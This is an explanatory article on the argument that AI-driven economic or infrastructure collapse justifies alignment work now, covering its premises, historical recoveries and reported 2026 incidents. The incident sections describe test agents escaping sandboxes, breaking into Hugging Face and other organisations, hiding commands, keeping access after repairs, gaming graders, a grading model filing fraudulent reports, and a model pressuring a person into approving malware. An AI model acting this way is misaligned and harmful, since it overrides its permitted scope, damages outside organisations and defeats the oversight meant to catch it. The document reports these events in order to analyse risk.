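# Economic and societal collapse scenarios as a reason to work on AI safety and alignment now

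## What does the argument claim, and what would count as collapse?

AI safety is the field of research and engineering that tries to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from causing serious harm. The best-known reason to work in it is the fear that a machine far more capable than its makers could end human life. Another is the risk to the economy and to services people depend on, such as payments, power, food distribution and hospitals. Firms and governments may hand much of the work of running these to AI systems before anyone knows how to make the systems reliably do what people intend. The resulting failures could together cause a depression or something worse. Ways to prevent them take years to develop, so proponents conclude that the work has to start before the danger is obvious to everyone.

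The argument is hard to assess when stated this briefly, because "collapse" might mean a bad year for employment or the end of organised life, and people use "AI safety" for many different things.

### Four terms

AI safety includes testing, security and limits on use as well as alignment. A bank that lets a chatbot answer questions about an account but makes the customer confirm every transfer is practising AI safety, even though nobody has changed the chatbot itself. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers the design of reliable systems, the assessment of their downstream effects and the secure infrastructure in which evaluators run their tests.

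Alignment is the narrower task of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. For example, if someone tells a calendar assistant to keep Friday free, an aligned assistant declines new invitations for Friday but leaves an existing dentist's appointment in place.

A misaligned system pursues something other than what people intended, whether or not it appears to comply. For example, a customer-service chatbot rewarded for every complaint it closes may learn to close complaints without solving the customers' problems, and its manager would see only excellent figures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to produce, describes two ways this happens. Developers may give the system a goal that only approximates what they want, as with the chatbot. Or the goal may be fine, but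 the system may learn a different one from its training. In one experiment, researchers trained a game-playing program to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the program could still navigate well, but it ignored the coin and went to the old spot.

An AI agent uses software tools to take a series of actions, with little human direction between steps. If someone asks for a weekend in Lisbon, an agent searches for flights, compares hotels, pays with a stored card and adds the trip to the calendar. A chatbot without those tools could only make suggestions.

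Misalignment is different from unreliability. A system that invents a legal citation because it lacks the knowledge may have no wrong goal, so Bengio, Clare and colleagues treat reliability failures and loss of control in separate sections, though they class both as malfunctions. Alignment also depends on whose intentions count. Their glossary allows alignment with developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. A firm may deploy a system that does exactly what the firm wants and leaves everyone else worse off, and only alignment with society's interests would address that problem.

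### The five premises

Written out in full, the argument looks like this.

1. AI systems able to run or replace much economic activity may soon be in wide use.
2. Without better alignment, some of those systems will act in ways that people cannot readily correct.
3. Once an economy and its institutions depend on such systems, failures of this kind can grow into severe disruption or collapse.
4. Alignment work lowers the chance of that.
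5. Alignment work done early achieves more than the same work done late.

Therefore people should work on alignment now. The conclusion needs all five, which is easiest to see by dropping them in turn.

If a misaligned system is not widely used, it can still embarrass its maker and hurt its users, but it cannot bring down a payment network it isn't connected to.

Without the claim that AI systems cannot be "readily" corrected, dependence on AI starts to resemble dependence on electricity, where outages happen, some of them costly, and engineers repair them. A fault that a technician can find and reverse in an afternoon therefore does not qualify, however expensive the fault is. But the premise requires much less than what Bengio, Clare and colleagues call loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. For example,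 a hospital may be unable to readily correct its scheduling system simply because the wards cannot function while it is off.

Without the claim that failures spread, the argument describes only local failures. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes two ways they could spread. In a tightly optimised supply chain, a minor disruption can set off feedback loops with effects far out of proportion to the cause. A first effect can also produce a second one of a different kind, as when automation causes mass unemployment, which then causes political instability and societal breakdown. In that last example the AI may be working exactly as its owners intended, so collapse could happen even if the second premise is false, and alignment in the narrow sense would then have been the wrong thing to fund. The evidence for spread is thin in places.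 In one version, the erosion of people's own judgement accumulates across economic, political and social systems until it crosses a threshold. Bengio, Clare and colleagues call this highly speculative and add that nobody has the methods to measure it.

The argument's fourth premise is that alignment work helps. Without it, collapse may be a grave problem, but the argument gives no reason to address it through alignment work. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, denies the premise for the most extreme dangers, arguing that much alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities and leaves the world just as vulnerable to them. He reasons that the techniques that make a system safe also make it useful, that others can repurpose them for models with fewer safeguards, and that safeguards are cheap to remove. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred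 dollars of further training made a freely available model much more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent. Nielsen is writing about machines that outperform people at nearly everything, and his central scenario is a deliberate plague, so his objection does not fully apply to failures such as a misfiring payment system. It does show that the fourth premise is about a net effect. If better alignment makes firms confident enough to deploy agents far more widely, the safety gain per system has to outweigh the added exposure.

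Drop the claim about timing, finally, and one can accept everything else and still wait.

A little arithmetic shows how the pieces combine. Let *p*₁ be the probability of wide use, *p*₂ the probability of uncorrectable misalignment given wide use, and *p*₃ the probability of severe disruption given both. Let *L* be the loss if it happens, and let *r* be the fraction of the danger that alignment work removes, which differs according to whether people start early or late. The expected benefit of starting early is then

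*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × (*r*_early − *r*_late) × *L*.

If any factor is zero, the whole product is zero. With invented probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and a difference of 0.1 between early and late work, the product is 0.002. World output is somewhat above $100 trillion a year, so a fall of 15 per cent (about what the world lost in the early 1930s) would cost some $15 trillion in a single year. Multiplying that loss by 0.002 gives $30 billion. Small probabilities therefore do not defeat the argument by themselves, because the loss is so large. This also makes the argument easy to abuse, since anyone can increase *L* until they get the answer they want, which is one reason to be strict about what counts as collapse.

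### Who makes the argument

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), published in *Science* in May 2024, is the closest thing to a canonical statement of the argument. It is a short paper with 25 authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two founders of modern machine learning. They ask readers to take seriously the possibility that AI systems could outperform people across many critical domains within this decade or the next. They expect some of those systems to pursue unintended goals, because the reward signal in training rarely captures the whole objective and the training data never cover every situation. The most important step for an economic collapse is that, as AI becomes faster and cheaper than human workers, companies, governments and militaries may have to deploy it widely and cut back on expensive human checking, or lose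 to competitors who do. People would then hand over critical roles in society without anyone having to seize them.

They argued that the costs of being unprepared "far outweigh those of premature preparation." Citing estimates that 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications dealt with safety, they asked large companies and public funders to give at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. Before taking high-risk steps, developers would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk stays within acceptable limits. Companies would also make "if-then" commitments, stating in advance what protective measures they will take if their systems show specified dangerous capabilities. Governments would build institutions able to license the most powerful systems, restrict their autonomy in key roles and halt them if necessary.

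Some of this has since happened, at least on paper. Bengio, Clare and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025, most without being legally required to.

The 2023 paper only partly supports the argument about collapse. It focuses on a worse outcome, the marginalisation or extinction of humanity, and treats economic breakdown mainly as a step towards it, for instance when AI systems exploit flaws in the software behind banking and supply chains. It is legitimate to cite the paper's mechanism for the narrower economic claim without adopting that outcome, but the five premises above are a reconstruction. The paper also argues from how such systems work, with little evidence from observed harm, and acknowledges that researchers had not agreed on how exactly the extreme risks would arise or how to manage them.

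The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes no specific policy recommendations, so it does not make the argument itself, but it provides evidence on parts of it. It reports that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, which bears on how soon AI may be in wide use, although adoption ranged from over half the working-age population in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates to under 10 per cent in many poorer countries. Its evidence ends before December 2025, so it may already be dated. On loss of control, it reports deep disagreement among experts, some of whom find the extreme scenarios implausible, but says that managing the risk "could require substantial advance preparation despite existing uncertainties." It also describes an "evidence dilemma" that complicates the last premise, in which a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work,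 while one that waits for proof may leave society exposed. The report does not connect job losses, unreliable agents, loss of control and its other separate topics into a single path to economic collapse.

### A scale of severity

Chin calls a risk catastrophic if it could cause great harm on a wide scale, such as several million deaths or severe disruption to the world's political and social order. This definition is so broad that two people can agree that AI poses a catastrophic risk while having very different events in mind. Four steps distinguish these events.

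| Step | What fails | Historical case | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep recession | Output and jobs fall; banks, services and courts keep working | United States, 1981–82 | Output passed its earlier peak within about two years |
| Severe disruption | A depression, a financial crisis or a long loss of essential services, from which institutions can still recover | The Great Depression of the 1930s | US output regained its 1929 level in about seven years; employment took longer |
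| Societal collapse | A lasting loss, over a large area, of the essential services, production and public order that a population depends on | Britain after the end of Roman rule, about 410 | Towns and regular coinage took centuries to return |
| Irreversible collapse | The above, with the capacity to rebuild permanently lost | None in modern times | |

In the American recession of 1981–82, unemployment reached 10.8 per cent and output fell by a little under 3 per cent. The recession was miserable for people who lost their jobs, but society didn't have to reinvent any technologies or institutions afterwards.

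The Great Depression was far more severe. Between 1929 and 1933, real output in the United States fell by a little over a quarter and industrial production by nearly half. Unemployment rose from about 3 per cent to about 25 per cent. The economist Michael Darby later argued for lower figures, especially for the middle of the decade, because the standard series counts people in federal work-relief jobs as unemployed. About 9,000 American banks failed. In Germany, registered unemployment reached about six million early in 1932.

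Yet the factories, the railways and most of the state were still intact. Recovery came partly through decisions that a few officials could take and enforce. In March 1933 President Roosevelt closed every bank in the country, and examiners let the sound ones reopen over the following days. Weeks later the government loosened the dollar's tie to gold. The Depression was recoverable because people could stop the failing system, see which parts were sound and restart those. The second premise raises the possibility of an AI disruption in which nobody could do the equivalent, which would be worse than one would judge from its output figures.

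An economy can recover from a crisis even when the political order does not survive it. In Germany, output and employment also recovered, but under a dictatorship that the Depression had helped bring to power.

Roman Britain is an example of societal collapse. Around 400, it had a money economy, towns, and potteries that mass-produced wheel-made ware for ordinary households. Within a couple of generations, all of these were gone. Bryan Ward-Perkins argues in *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005) that economic life on the island sank below its pre-Roman level. Historians dispute how violent the change was and how much peasants minded it, but the archaeological evidence that crafts were lost is harder to dispute.

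There is no modern example of irreversible collapse, for reasons that limit what we can learn from history. Past collapses were regional. Coinage, writing and building in stone came back to Britain from across the Channel, where they had never died out. The Greeks lost writing when their Bronze Age palaces fell, then took a new alphabet from the Phoenicians several centuries later. A society would normally need to have no such neighbours to permanently lose the ability to rebuild. The Norse settlements in Greenland, which vanished in the fifteenth century, are perhaps the nearest thing to a permanent loss, but they held a few thousand people at most and Europe carried on without them. Permanence is also a claim about the whole future, so no observation up to the present can establish it. There is a selection effect too, because historians can only live in a world where the worst has not happened.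 The lack of examples is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

### What research on collapse has found about recovery

The standard modern account is Joseph Tainter's *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). Tainter, an anthropologist, defined collapse as a rapid and significant loss of an established level of social and political complexity, by which he meant layers of officials, specialists, armies and infrastructure. His explanation is economic. Societies solve problems by adding complexity, starting with the solutions that give the most benefit for the resources they use. Each further layer takes more resources and brings less benefit. Eventually the society uses nearly all its resources to maintain itself, has no reserve when a shock comes, and falls back to a simpler arrangement that it can sustain. His best-known case is the late Roman Empire, which raised taxes and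 debased its silver coins to pay for an army that won it no new territory.

Collapse in Tainter's sense can be a kind of economising, and the simpler society that follows may be quite stable, so recovery to the former level of complexity is not guaranteed. He also thought that collapse required a power vacuum, because strong neighbours would otherwise absorb or prop up a weak state. Since states now cover the whole inhabited world, he concluded that any future collapse would have to be global.

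Luke Kemp's *Goliath's Curse* (2025) covers a longer run of cases and focuses more on who gains and who loses. Kemp calls states and empires built on domination "Goliaths" and blames their fragility largely on inequality and increasingly extractive elites. He argues that for many ordinary people the fall of such a state was survivable and sometimes an improvement, because taxes and conscription stopped and people who already grew their own food kept growing it. He does not extend this argument to the present, when states have nuclear weapons, their economies depend on one another, and most of their citizens could not feed themselves for a season.

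Haydn Belfield's chapter "Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk" (2023) brings this historical work together with the study of threats to humanity's long-term future. For that future, it matters whether the survivors rebuild and what sort of society they rebuild, as well as how much damage the collapse does. Some writers are fairly confident that survivors would rebuild. William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), argues that recovery is likely even after enormous loss of life, and points to how quickly Hiroshima became a working city again. One of his main worries is that earlier generations have already burned much of the easily accessible coal, which a second industrial revolution might need.

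How much of this carries over to a collapse that AI brings about?

An economic breakdown leaves buildings, machines and people in place, as the Depression did, so recovery starts from a far better position than in a bombed city. Knowledge today also exists in millions of copies. Historically, populations have generally been hard to destroy and have reorganised themselves in some form, so the failure of a payment system does not by itself imply the end of civilisation.

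But each of the great recoveries relied on conditions that an AI failure might remove. Rescuers came from outside the affected region. If most countries run the same few models, one flaw could cause correlated failure, in which many systems fail at once, and there might be no unaffected region to send help. The survivors of past collapses also still had the skills they needed, which a workforce that has let machines do a job for a generation may have lost. Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe a small piece of evidence for this, a clinical study in which doctors became about 6 per cent worse at detecting tumours unaided after some months of working with AI. That is one study with a modest effect, and the doctors had trained without AI, so it is weak evidence about people who never learned the skill.

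The remaining difference is whether the cause goes away. Droughts end, but a misaligned system might keep running while people try to repair the damage. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues suggest that future systems could avoid human intervention by copying themselves across servers, as computer worms do. Invading armies also adapt to resistance, and societies have recovered from many invasions, but usually after the invaders had left, lost or settled down to govern.

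Past recoveries are decent evidence that people would survive an AI-driven collapse and organise themselves somehow. But they are a poor guide to how long rebuilding would take if the knowledge needed to run the economy had moved from people to the AI systems that failed.

### Three permanent endpoints

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates three outcomes that people tend to conflate in public debate. Human extinction means that everyone has died. Irreversible civilisational collapse means that people may survive but have permanently lost the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilisation. Permanent human disempowerment means that people have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic way of regaining it, which could happen even to a population that is numerous, healthy and rich.

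The endpoints can overlap, and none of them follows from another. Sienicki and Sienicki also separate how long a collapse lasts from whether it is reversible. Essential capacities might stay low for centuries while recovery remains possible throughout, which is roughly what happened in Britain. Recovery also doesn't have to reproduce present institutions or technology. They set no numerical threshold for collapse, and leave anyone making an empirical claim to specify which functions have failed and what would count as restoring them.

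Their main point is that anyone who claims AI could cause extinction or another permanent endpoint has to prove more than that it could cause severe disruption. A first failure leads to permanent loss only if it has consequences in the real world, those consequences spread, attempts to intervene fail, and the survivors cannot preserve or rebuild what matters. Each of these steps needs its own argument, and evidence for one is not evidence for the next.

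They express the last part of this as a product. If *p*_cat is the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe and *Q*_cat the probability that humanity, having suffered one, avoids all three permanent endpoints, then the probability of a permanent outcome by way of catastrophe is

*p*_cat × (1 − *Q*_cat).

They put no numbers in, rightly, since nobody has good ones. But suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent. Someone who trusts the historical record of recovery and sets *Q*_cat at 95 per cent gets a permanent outcome with a probability of 0.5 per cent. Someone who thinks that the record transfers badly to AI, and says 70 per cent, gets 3 per cent. The sixfold difference owes nothing to any disagreement about AI's power to cause a catastrophe. (Gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people's participation, could reach a permanent endpoint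 with no catastrophe at all, so they count it in a separate term.)

The paper is conceptual and contains no new data, so it cannot be used to estimate how likely any of this is. It does help identify which claim the collapse argument should defend. The third premise covers severe disruption or collapse, and severe disruption may well be enough for the conclusion to follow. A second Great Depression would justify a good deal of preventive research even if recovery were certain. Proponents who claim only severe disruption have much less to prove, but their case for acting now is weaker. People can learn from a disruption they recover from, so a sceptic may reasonably ask why those lessons could not wait until then.

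## Could AI systems that exceed their instructions disable essential services?

The most direct route to collapse is for an AI agent to disable an essential service. Part of this happened in 2026, when agents that three American companies were testing accessed outside organisations' systems without permission. None of the known cases left the public without power, water or a way to pay, and several further failures would be needed for that to happen.

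### From one unauthorised action to a long outage

In a hypothetical case, a water company gives an agent access to its pump scheduling software and asks it to cut the electricity bill. The agent calculates that it could save more at a treatment plant outside its task, and logs in there with a password from an old maintenance file. The supplier of the pump software also serves forty other water companies, which receive the agent's changes in the next shared update. The gauges show normal readings, so staff do nothing for a day. When they do act, they find that nobody on duty has ever run the plant by hand, and customers have no water for weeks.

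Almost any step in this scenario could go differently. The company could let the agent read the pump schedule but not change it, or keep the treatment works on a separate network. A mechanical relief valve opens at a certain pressure whatever the software does. An aligned agent would leave the treatment works alone or ask first, and a rule that a person must approve every change might still catch a misaligned one. The supplier can limit the damage from a bad update by sending every update to two or three customers first and waiting. Staff can spot trouble if some of their gauges do not depend on the software they are checking, and they can stop it if they can cancel the agent's passwords without also stopping the pumps. The taps would stay dry for weeks only if the company also lacked spare parts, clean backups and neighbours who can help.

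Sienicki and Sienicki caution that even if barriers counted in this way close one route, we learn little about the overall risk until someone has looked for other routes and for weaknesses that the barriers share.

Shared weaknesses can matter more than the number of barriers. Suppose a hospital has two backup systems, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing in an emergency. If the failures are independent, it loses both once in 10,000 emergencies. But some causes, such as a flaw in software that both systems run, take out both together. Reliability engineers often handle this with the beta-factor model. If *q* is the chance that one system fails and *β* is the share of failures with a common cause, the chance of losing both is about

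*βq* + ((1 − *β*)*q*)².

With *q* = 0.01 and *β* = 0.1, that comes to roughly 1 in 925, about eleven times the independent figure, and the common cause accounts for over 90% of it. A third backup running the same software would hardly help. This is why correlated failure is such a worry for infrastructure that runs on a few AI models. A firm that uses one copy of a model to supervise another may have a *β* well above 0.1, though that is a guess.

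### How ordinary failures have spread

On 14 August 2003, shortly after two in the afternoon, an alarm program stopped working in the control room of FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio. The operators did not know, and for more than an hour they did not realise that high-voltage lines were sagging into trees and shutting off. The company's computer staff knew that servers had failed but did not tell the control room. Just after four o'clock another overloaded line shut down, its load moved to neighbouring lines, and those shut down in turn. Within about eight minutes, more than 260 power stations went offline and some 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario lost power. The American and Canadian task force that investigated the blackout cited estimates that it cost the United States $4 billion to $10 billion. Most places had power again within two days, but parts of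 the United States waited four days and Ontario had rolling cuts for more than a week.

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs in the core of Microsoft Windows. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty update that made computers crash, and crash again each time they restarted. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, by which time it had disabled about 8.5 million machines. According to Business Standard's *How AI-assisted cyberattacks threaten critical infrastructure*, the US Congressional Research Service noted that this was less than 1 per cent of Windows machines. But the machines belonged disproportionately to large organisations, including airlines, banks, hospitals and government agencies. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Technicians often had to delete the bad file by hand at each computer, but CrowdStrike reported that about 97 per cent of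 the machines were running again after six days.

Chin draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who called some disasters "normal accidents" because small faults in a system with many tightly connected parts will sometimes combine in ways nobody foresaw. The blackout fits that description well. The CrowdStrike outage had a simpler cause, a single mistake that reached millions of machines at once. AI agents could cause a similar outage fairly easily if many organisations got them from the same supplier.

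People could recover from both the 2003 blackout and the CrowdStrike outage because the causes, which included trees touching power lines and a faulty file, did not change in response to repairs. In 2003, protective equipment had disconnected most generators and lines before they were damaged, and regions that still had power helped restart the rest. CrowdStrike knew which file was at fault, and computers stayed fixed once it was removed.

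The nearest precedent for an outage whose cause responds to repair efforts involves human attackers. In December 2015, hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. They also locked operators out of the controls and damaged the equipment used to run the substations remotely. The companies recovered quickly because they still had staff who knew how to run the network without computers. Staff drove to the substations and restored power by hand within about six hours, but they had to keep operating some substations manually for months. An AI agent could attempt the same thing at many more sites at once. It could regain control through hidden access, show operators false readings, or damage a large transformer, which can take two years or more to replace.

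### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability, and it meant to keep each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to the internet or to other agents. According to OpenAI's technical report that August, agents used a flaw in an internal software store to reach the internet, where they found passwords and access keys that people had left exposed. Between 11 and 13 July, they used these and further flaws to get into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers worldwide.

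In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, counted about 1,200 agents on a message board that the agents had improvised inside the software store. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most seem to have been looking for a way to fool the program that graded their test. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and some noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task before going ahead. The attack would have gained them nothing, because the grader did not make the check they were trying to defeat, as OpenAI explained in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

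The intrusion did limited damage. The agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one machine, downloaded four private collections of code and obtained some internal data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets that other people download. If they had, the intrusion could have spread to many developers. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or on the availability of its products.

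The response was slow. A team inside OpenAI had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 4 July the agents' traffic overwhelmed the software store. OpenAI took the store offline the next day, repaired it and restarted its tests on 7 July. As at FirstEnergy, some people had the warning signs, but those in charge of the response did not understand them. Activity fell after many agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and METR could not find out why. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the break-in.

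Two details suggest that damage by an agent could be hard to repair. OpenAI's repairs in early July wiped out the message board, but by 8 July agents had built another by a different method. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. Neither required a long-term plan, because each new group of agents had a task to finish and used what it found.

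METR also found that agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined, though only on a small scale. An investigator who relies on such transcripts might not see what an agent did. METR's findings are themselves limited, because its team had six days at OpenAI's offices, did not check OpenAI's report, and left much of the reading to AI tools that it describes as often unreliable.

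### Other incidents in 2026

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a model broke into real systems, which belonged to three organisations in all. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a contractor had left the connection open.

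Four of the six runs hit the same company, where Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It recognised the company was real and continued anyway. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used the passwords it obtained there to get further in. In the remaining run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded the target was real.

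The package shows how an agent's action can spread through shared software to people the agent never targeted. The registry's automatic security checks removed the package, but the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models mostly believed they were doing an exercise. That fits the run that stopped, but it is harder to accept for Opus 4.7, which continued after working out that the company was real. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in the milder interpretation. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this rate is a poor guide to everyday use because the tests told the models to attack something and ran without the usual safeguards.

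The Australian incident involved the portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. According to YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026), an OpenAI agent read non-public files and wrote files to an internal government server, and the authorities opened a forensic investigation. YAC News is a small outlet and its account is second-hand. It does not report that anyone went without treatment or a payment.

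Companies have since disclosed more incidents, many of them months after they happened. *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, an article in the Romanian outlet Financiarul that draws on reporting by *Fortune*, describes four that OpenAI disclosed in October. All four dated from June, and OpenAI discovered three of them only in August or September. In one, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet online and spent money from it without the owner's permission. In another, which OpenAI classed as critical, a model entered an organisation's internal system, changed it, downloaded 147,451 rows of data and kept its access even after its changes were reversed. In the other critical case, a model took 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website but did not interfere with the running of any hospital.

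In that last case, two barriers also failed together. Another AI model, which OpenAI used to grade the work, did not consistently flag the unauthorised download. In another incident on 6 October, the model assigned to do the checking tried to upload fraudulent reports of its own.

Some of the reported incidents are minor. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, where it went to spam. The timeline also lists crude and apparently unsuccessful attempts to hack Canada's national archives. The research group Transluce could not confidently attribute these attempts to OpenAI's agents.

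The total number of incidents is uncertain. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) counted five known cases from July and August in disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. OpenAI's own page listed 19 incidents in October. California sued the company the following month, and the suit alleges 80 or more incidents, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026). Inc. Russia reported that, according to the suit, OpenAI had notified dozens of organisations of intrusions. OpenAI denies systematic neglect of safety and argues that the suit singles it out for an industry-wide problem. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) gave a far larger number of cases under investigation. These sources evidently count different things, and a suspicious connection under investigation is not a confirmed break-in.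 But the confirmed cases are probably an undercount, because developers and victims have missed many incidents for weeks.

### The UK government's tests

According to Cross, agents tested by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent. The figure deserves some caution because Cross's article is a short summary in a trade publication.

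Test results may also be a poor guide to ordinary use, because a model may behave better or worse when it suspects that it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 had wrongly concluded that the real internet was simulated, partly because the date on the systems was 2026.

A case that Anthropic disclosed on 23 October is more worrying for operators who hope to step in. During one of the institute's tests, Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real person into approving malware for a software project. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began". Telling the model that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people did not reliably work. Anthropic says that its newer models are less likely to do this. An operator can still end the run without persuading the model, as long as nothing important stops along with it.

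### How far this is from weeks without power

These agents got into websites, databases, code and cloud servers. None of the confirmed cases involved an agent opening a circuit breaker or shutting a valve. Utilities often keep the systems that control physical equipment on separate networks, and many run old, specialised machinery that differs from one site to the next. The Ukrainian attack showed that this separation is imperfect, but it is a further obstacle, one the agents of 2026 did not have to overcome. Payment systems have less of this protection because they depend less on physical machinery, and the International Monetary Fund has warned about the damage cyberattacks could do to the financial system.

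An outage would also have done little for the agents, which were seeking passing grades, files and answers and needed the systems they broke into to keep running. A misaligned agent could still cause an outage as a side effect, as happened when the agents' traffic brought down OpenAI's software store. But the crash also exposed them. OpenAI found the administrator-level intrusion within a day, whereas quiet thefts of data went unnoticed for weeks or months. People notice at once when they lose power, so a failure of an essential service is unlikely to go undetected for long.

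The worse possibility is an agent that spreads quietly and causes trouble later, or that resists removal. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those in the Hugging Face attack could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Amodei has seen evidence that outsiders have not, but he also sells the technology, and his forecast is a judgement about models that did not yet exist. Damage on that scale would make the attack one of the most expensive technical failures in history, but it would be severe disruption only if essential services stayed down for a long time or the losses set off a financial crisis or a depression. There is no direct evidence on how long repairs would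 take, because no public service has yet gone down in an attack by agents.

For now, people are a bigger danger to infrastructure than agents acting on their own. Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, reported a wave of attacks on water systems and power plants by people using AI. Some attackers need no AI. Researchers found about 18,000 messages that OpenAI's agents had apparently left on public websites, including an obscure German wiki. Discussing that discovery in *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid*, Machine (2026) pointed out that saboteurs had just physically attacked power infrastructure in Germany.

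### Whether better defence offsets the danger

One counterargument is that the same models also strengthen defence. A model that can find a flaw in a water company's software can also help the software supplier fix it before anyone exploits it, and one fix can protect all the supplier's customers. The Hugging Face case gives this some support. The company first noticed the intrusion with the help of AI, then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It says this took hours instead of the usual days. OpenAI has since used its own models to look for weaknesses in its key systems, and it paused some training while it improved its safeguards.

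The commercial models that Hugging Face tried first unexpectedly refused to help it study the attack, because their safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face had to use GLM-5.2 instead, a model that anyone can download and run. It recommends that defenders prepare for this problem in advance, but a small water company probably won't.

Fixing flaws takes longer than finding them, and rushing the fixes carries its own risks. In November 2026, a run of failures hit Microsoft's email service, American flights, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the internal network of the US National Security Agency. Microsoft's outage lasted about 24 hours. Staff in British hospitals and doctors' surgeries lost access to email and to systems for sharing patient information, according to Business Standard. The official explanations were mundane, including a router installation, a software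 bug and scheduled maintenance. Officials said they had no evidence of a cyberattack.

But there may still have been a common cause. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) relays reports that banks and security officials told Congress that hurried updates caused the outages. AI had been finding security flaws very quickly, and organisations were trying to fix them all at once. The headline overstates AI's role, since on this account people installed the updates and no agent attacked anyone. In the L.A. Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026), T.J. Marlin, who runs an AI security company, thought so many coincidental failures improbable and suspected a shared cause, while Herbert Lin of Stanford University thought a common agent behind them very unlikely. They could both be right if the shared cause was a rush to fix newly found flaws.

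AI cyberdefence works best where one supplier, such as a large cloud company, can test a fix and send it to everyone quickly. It works less well in hospitals and water treatment plants, where operators may have to shut down old equipment to update it, and a bad update may do as much harm as an intruder.

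## Could AI cause a financial crisis?

A financial crisis starts when savers and lenders stop trusting that they will get their money back. They withdraw it or refuse to lend, and even sound businesses then struggle to pay wages and suppliers. AI could cause this in three ways. Trading or lending systems built on the same models might all sell at once. A cyberattack on a bank, a payment network or a supplier that many banks share might make people doubt that their money is safe. Finally, even if no AI system is misaligned, investors might lose faith in the AI industry, which has borrowed heavily.

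In *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, written for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) summarise the fund's October 2026 Global Financial Stability Report. They name three near-term triggers: a fall in the price of AI-related assets, a sharp rise in the interest that governments pay on their bonds, and cyberattacks. They do not list herding by AI traders. Bentzien (2026) reports in *IWF sieht drei Hauptrisiken für Finanzstabilität* that the IMF considers these triggers a threat to the whole financial system only if existing weaknesses amplify them enough to disrupt lending and seriously harm the economy.

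### Trading systems that sell together

The best-known crash driven by machines is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which two American regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, reconstructed in a joint report. Share prices had been falling all day, partly because of worries about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m., an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, tied to the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The program sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

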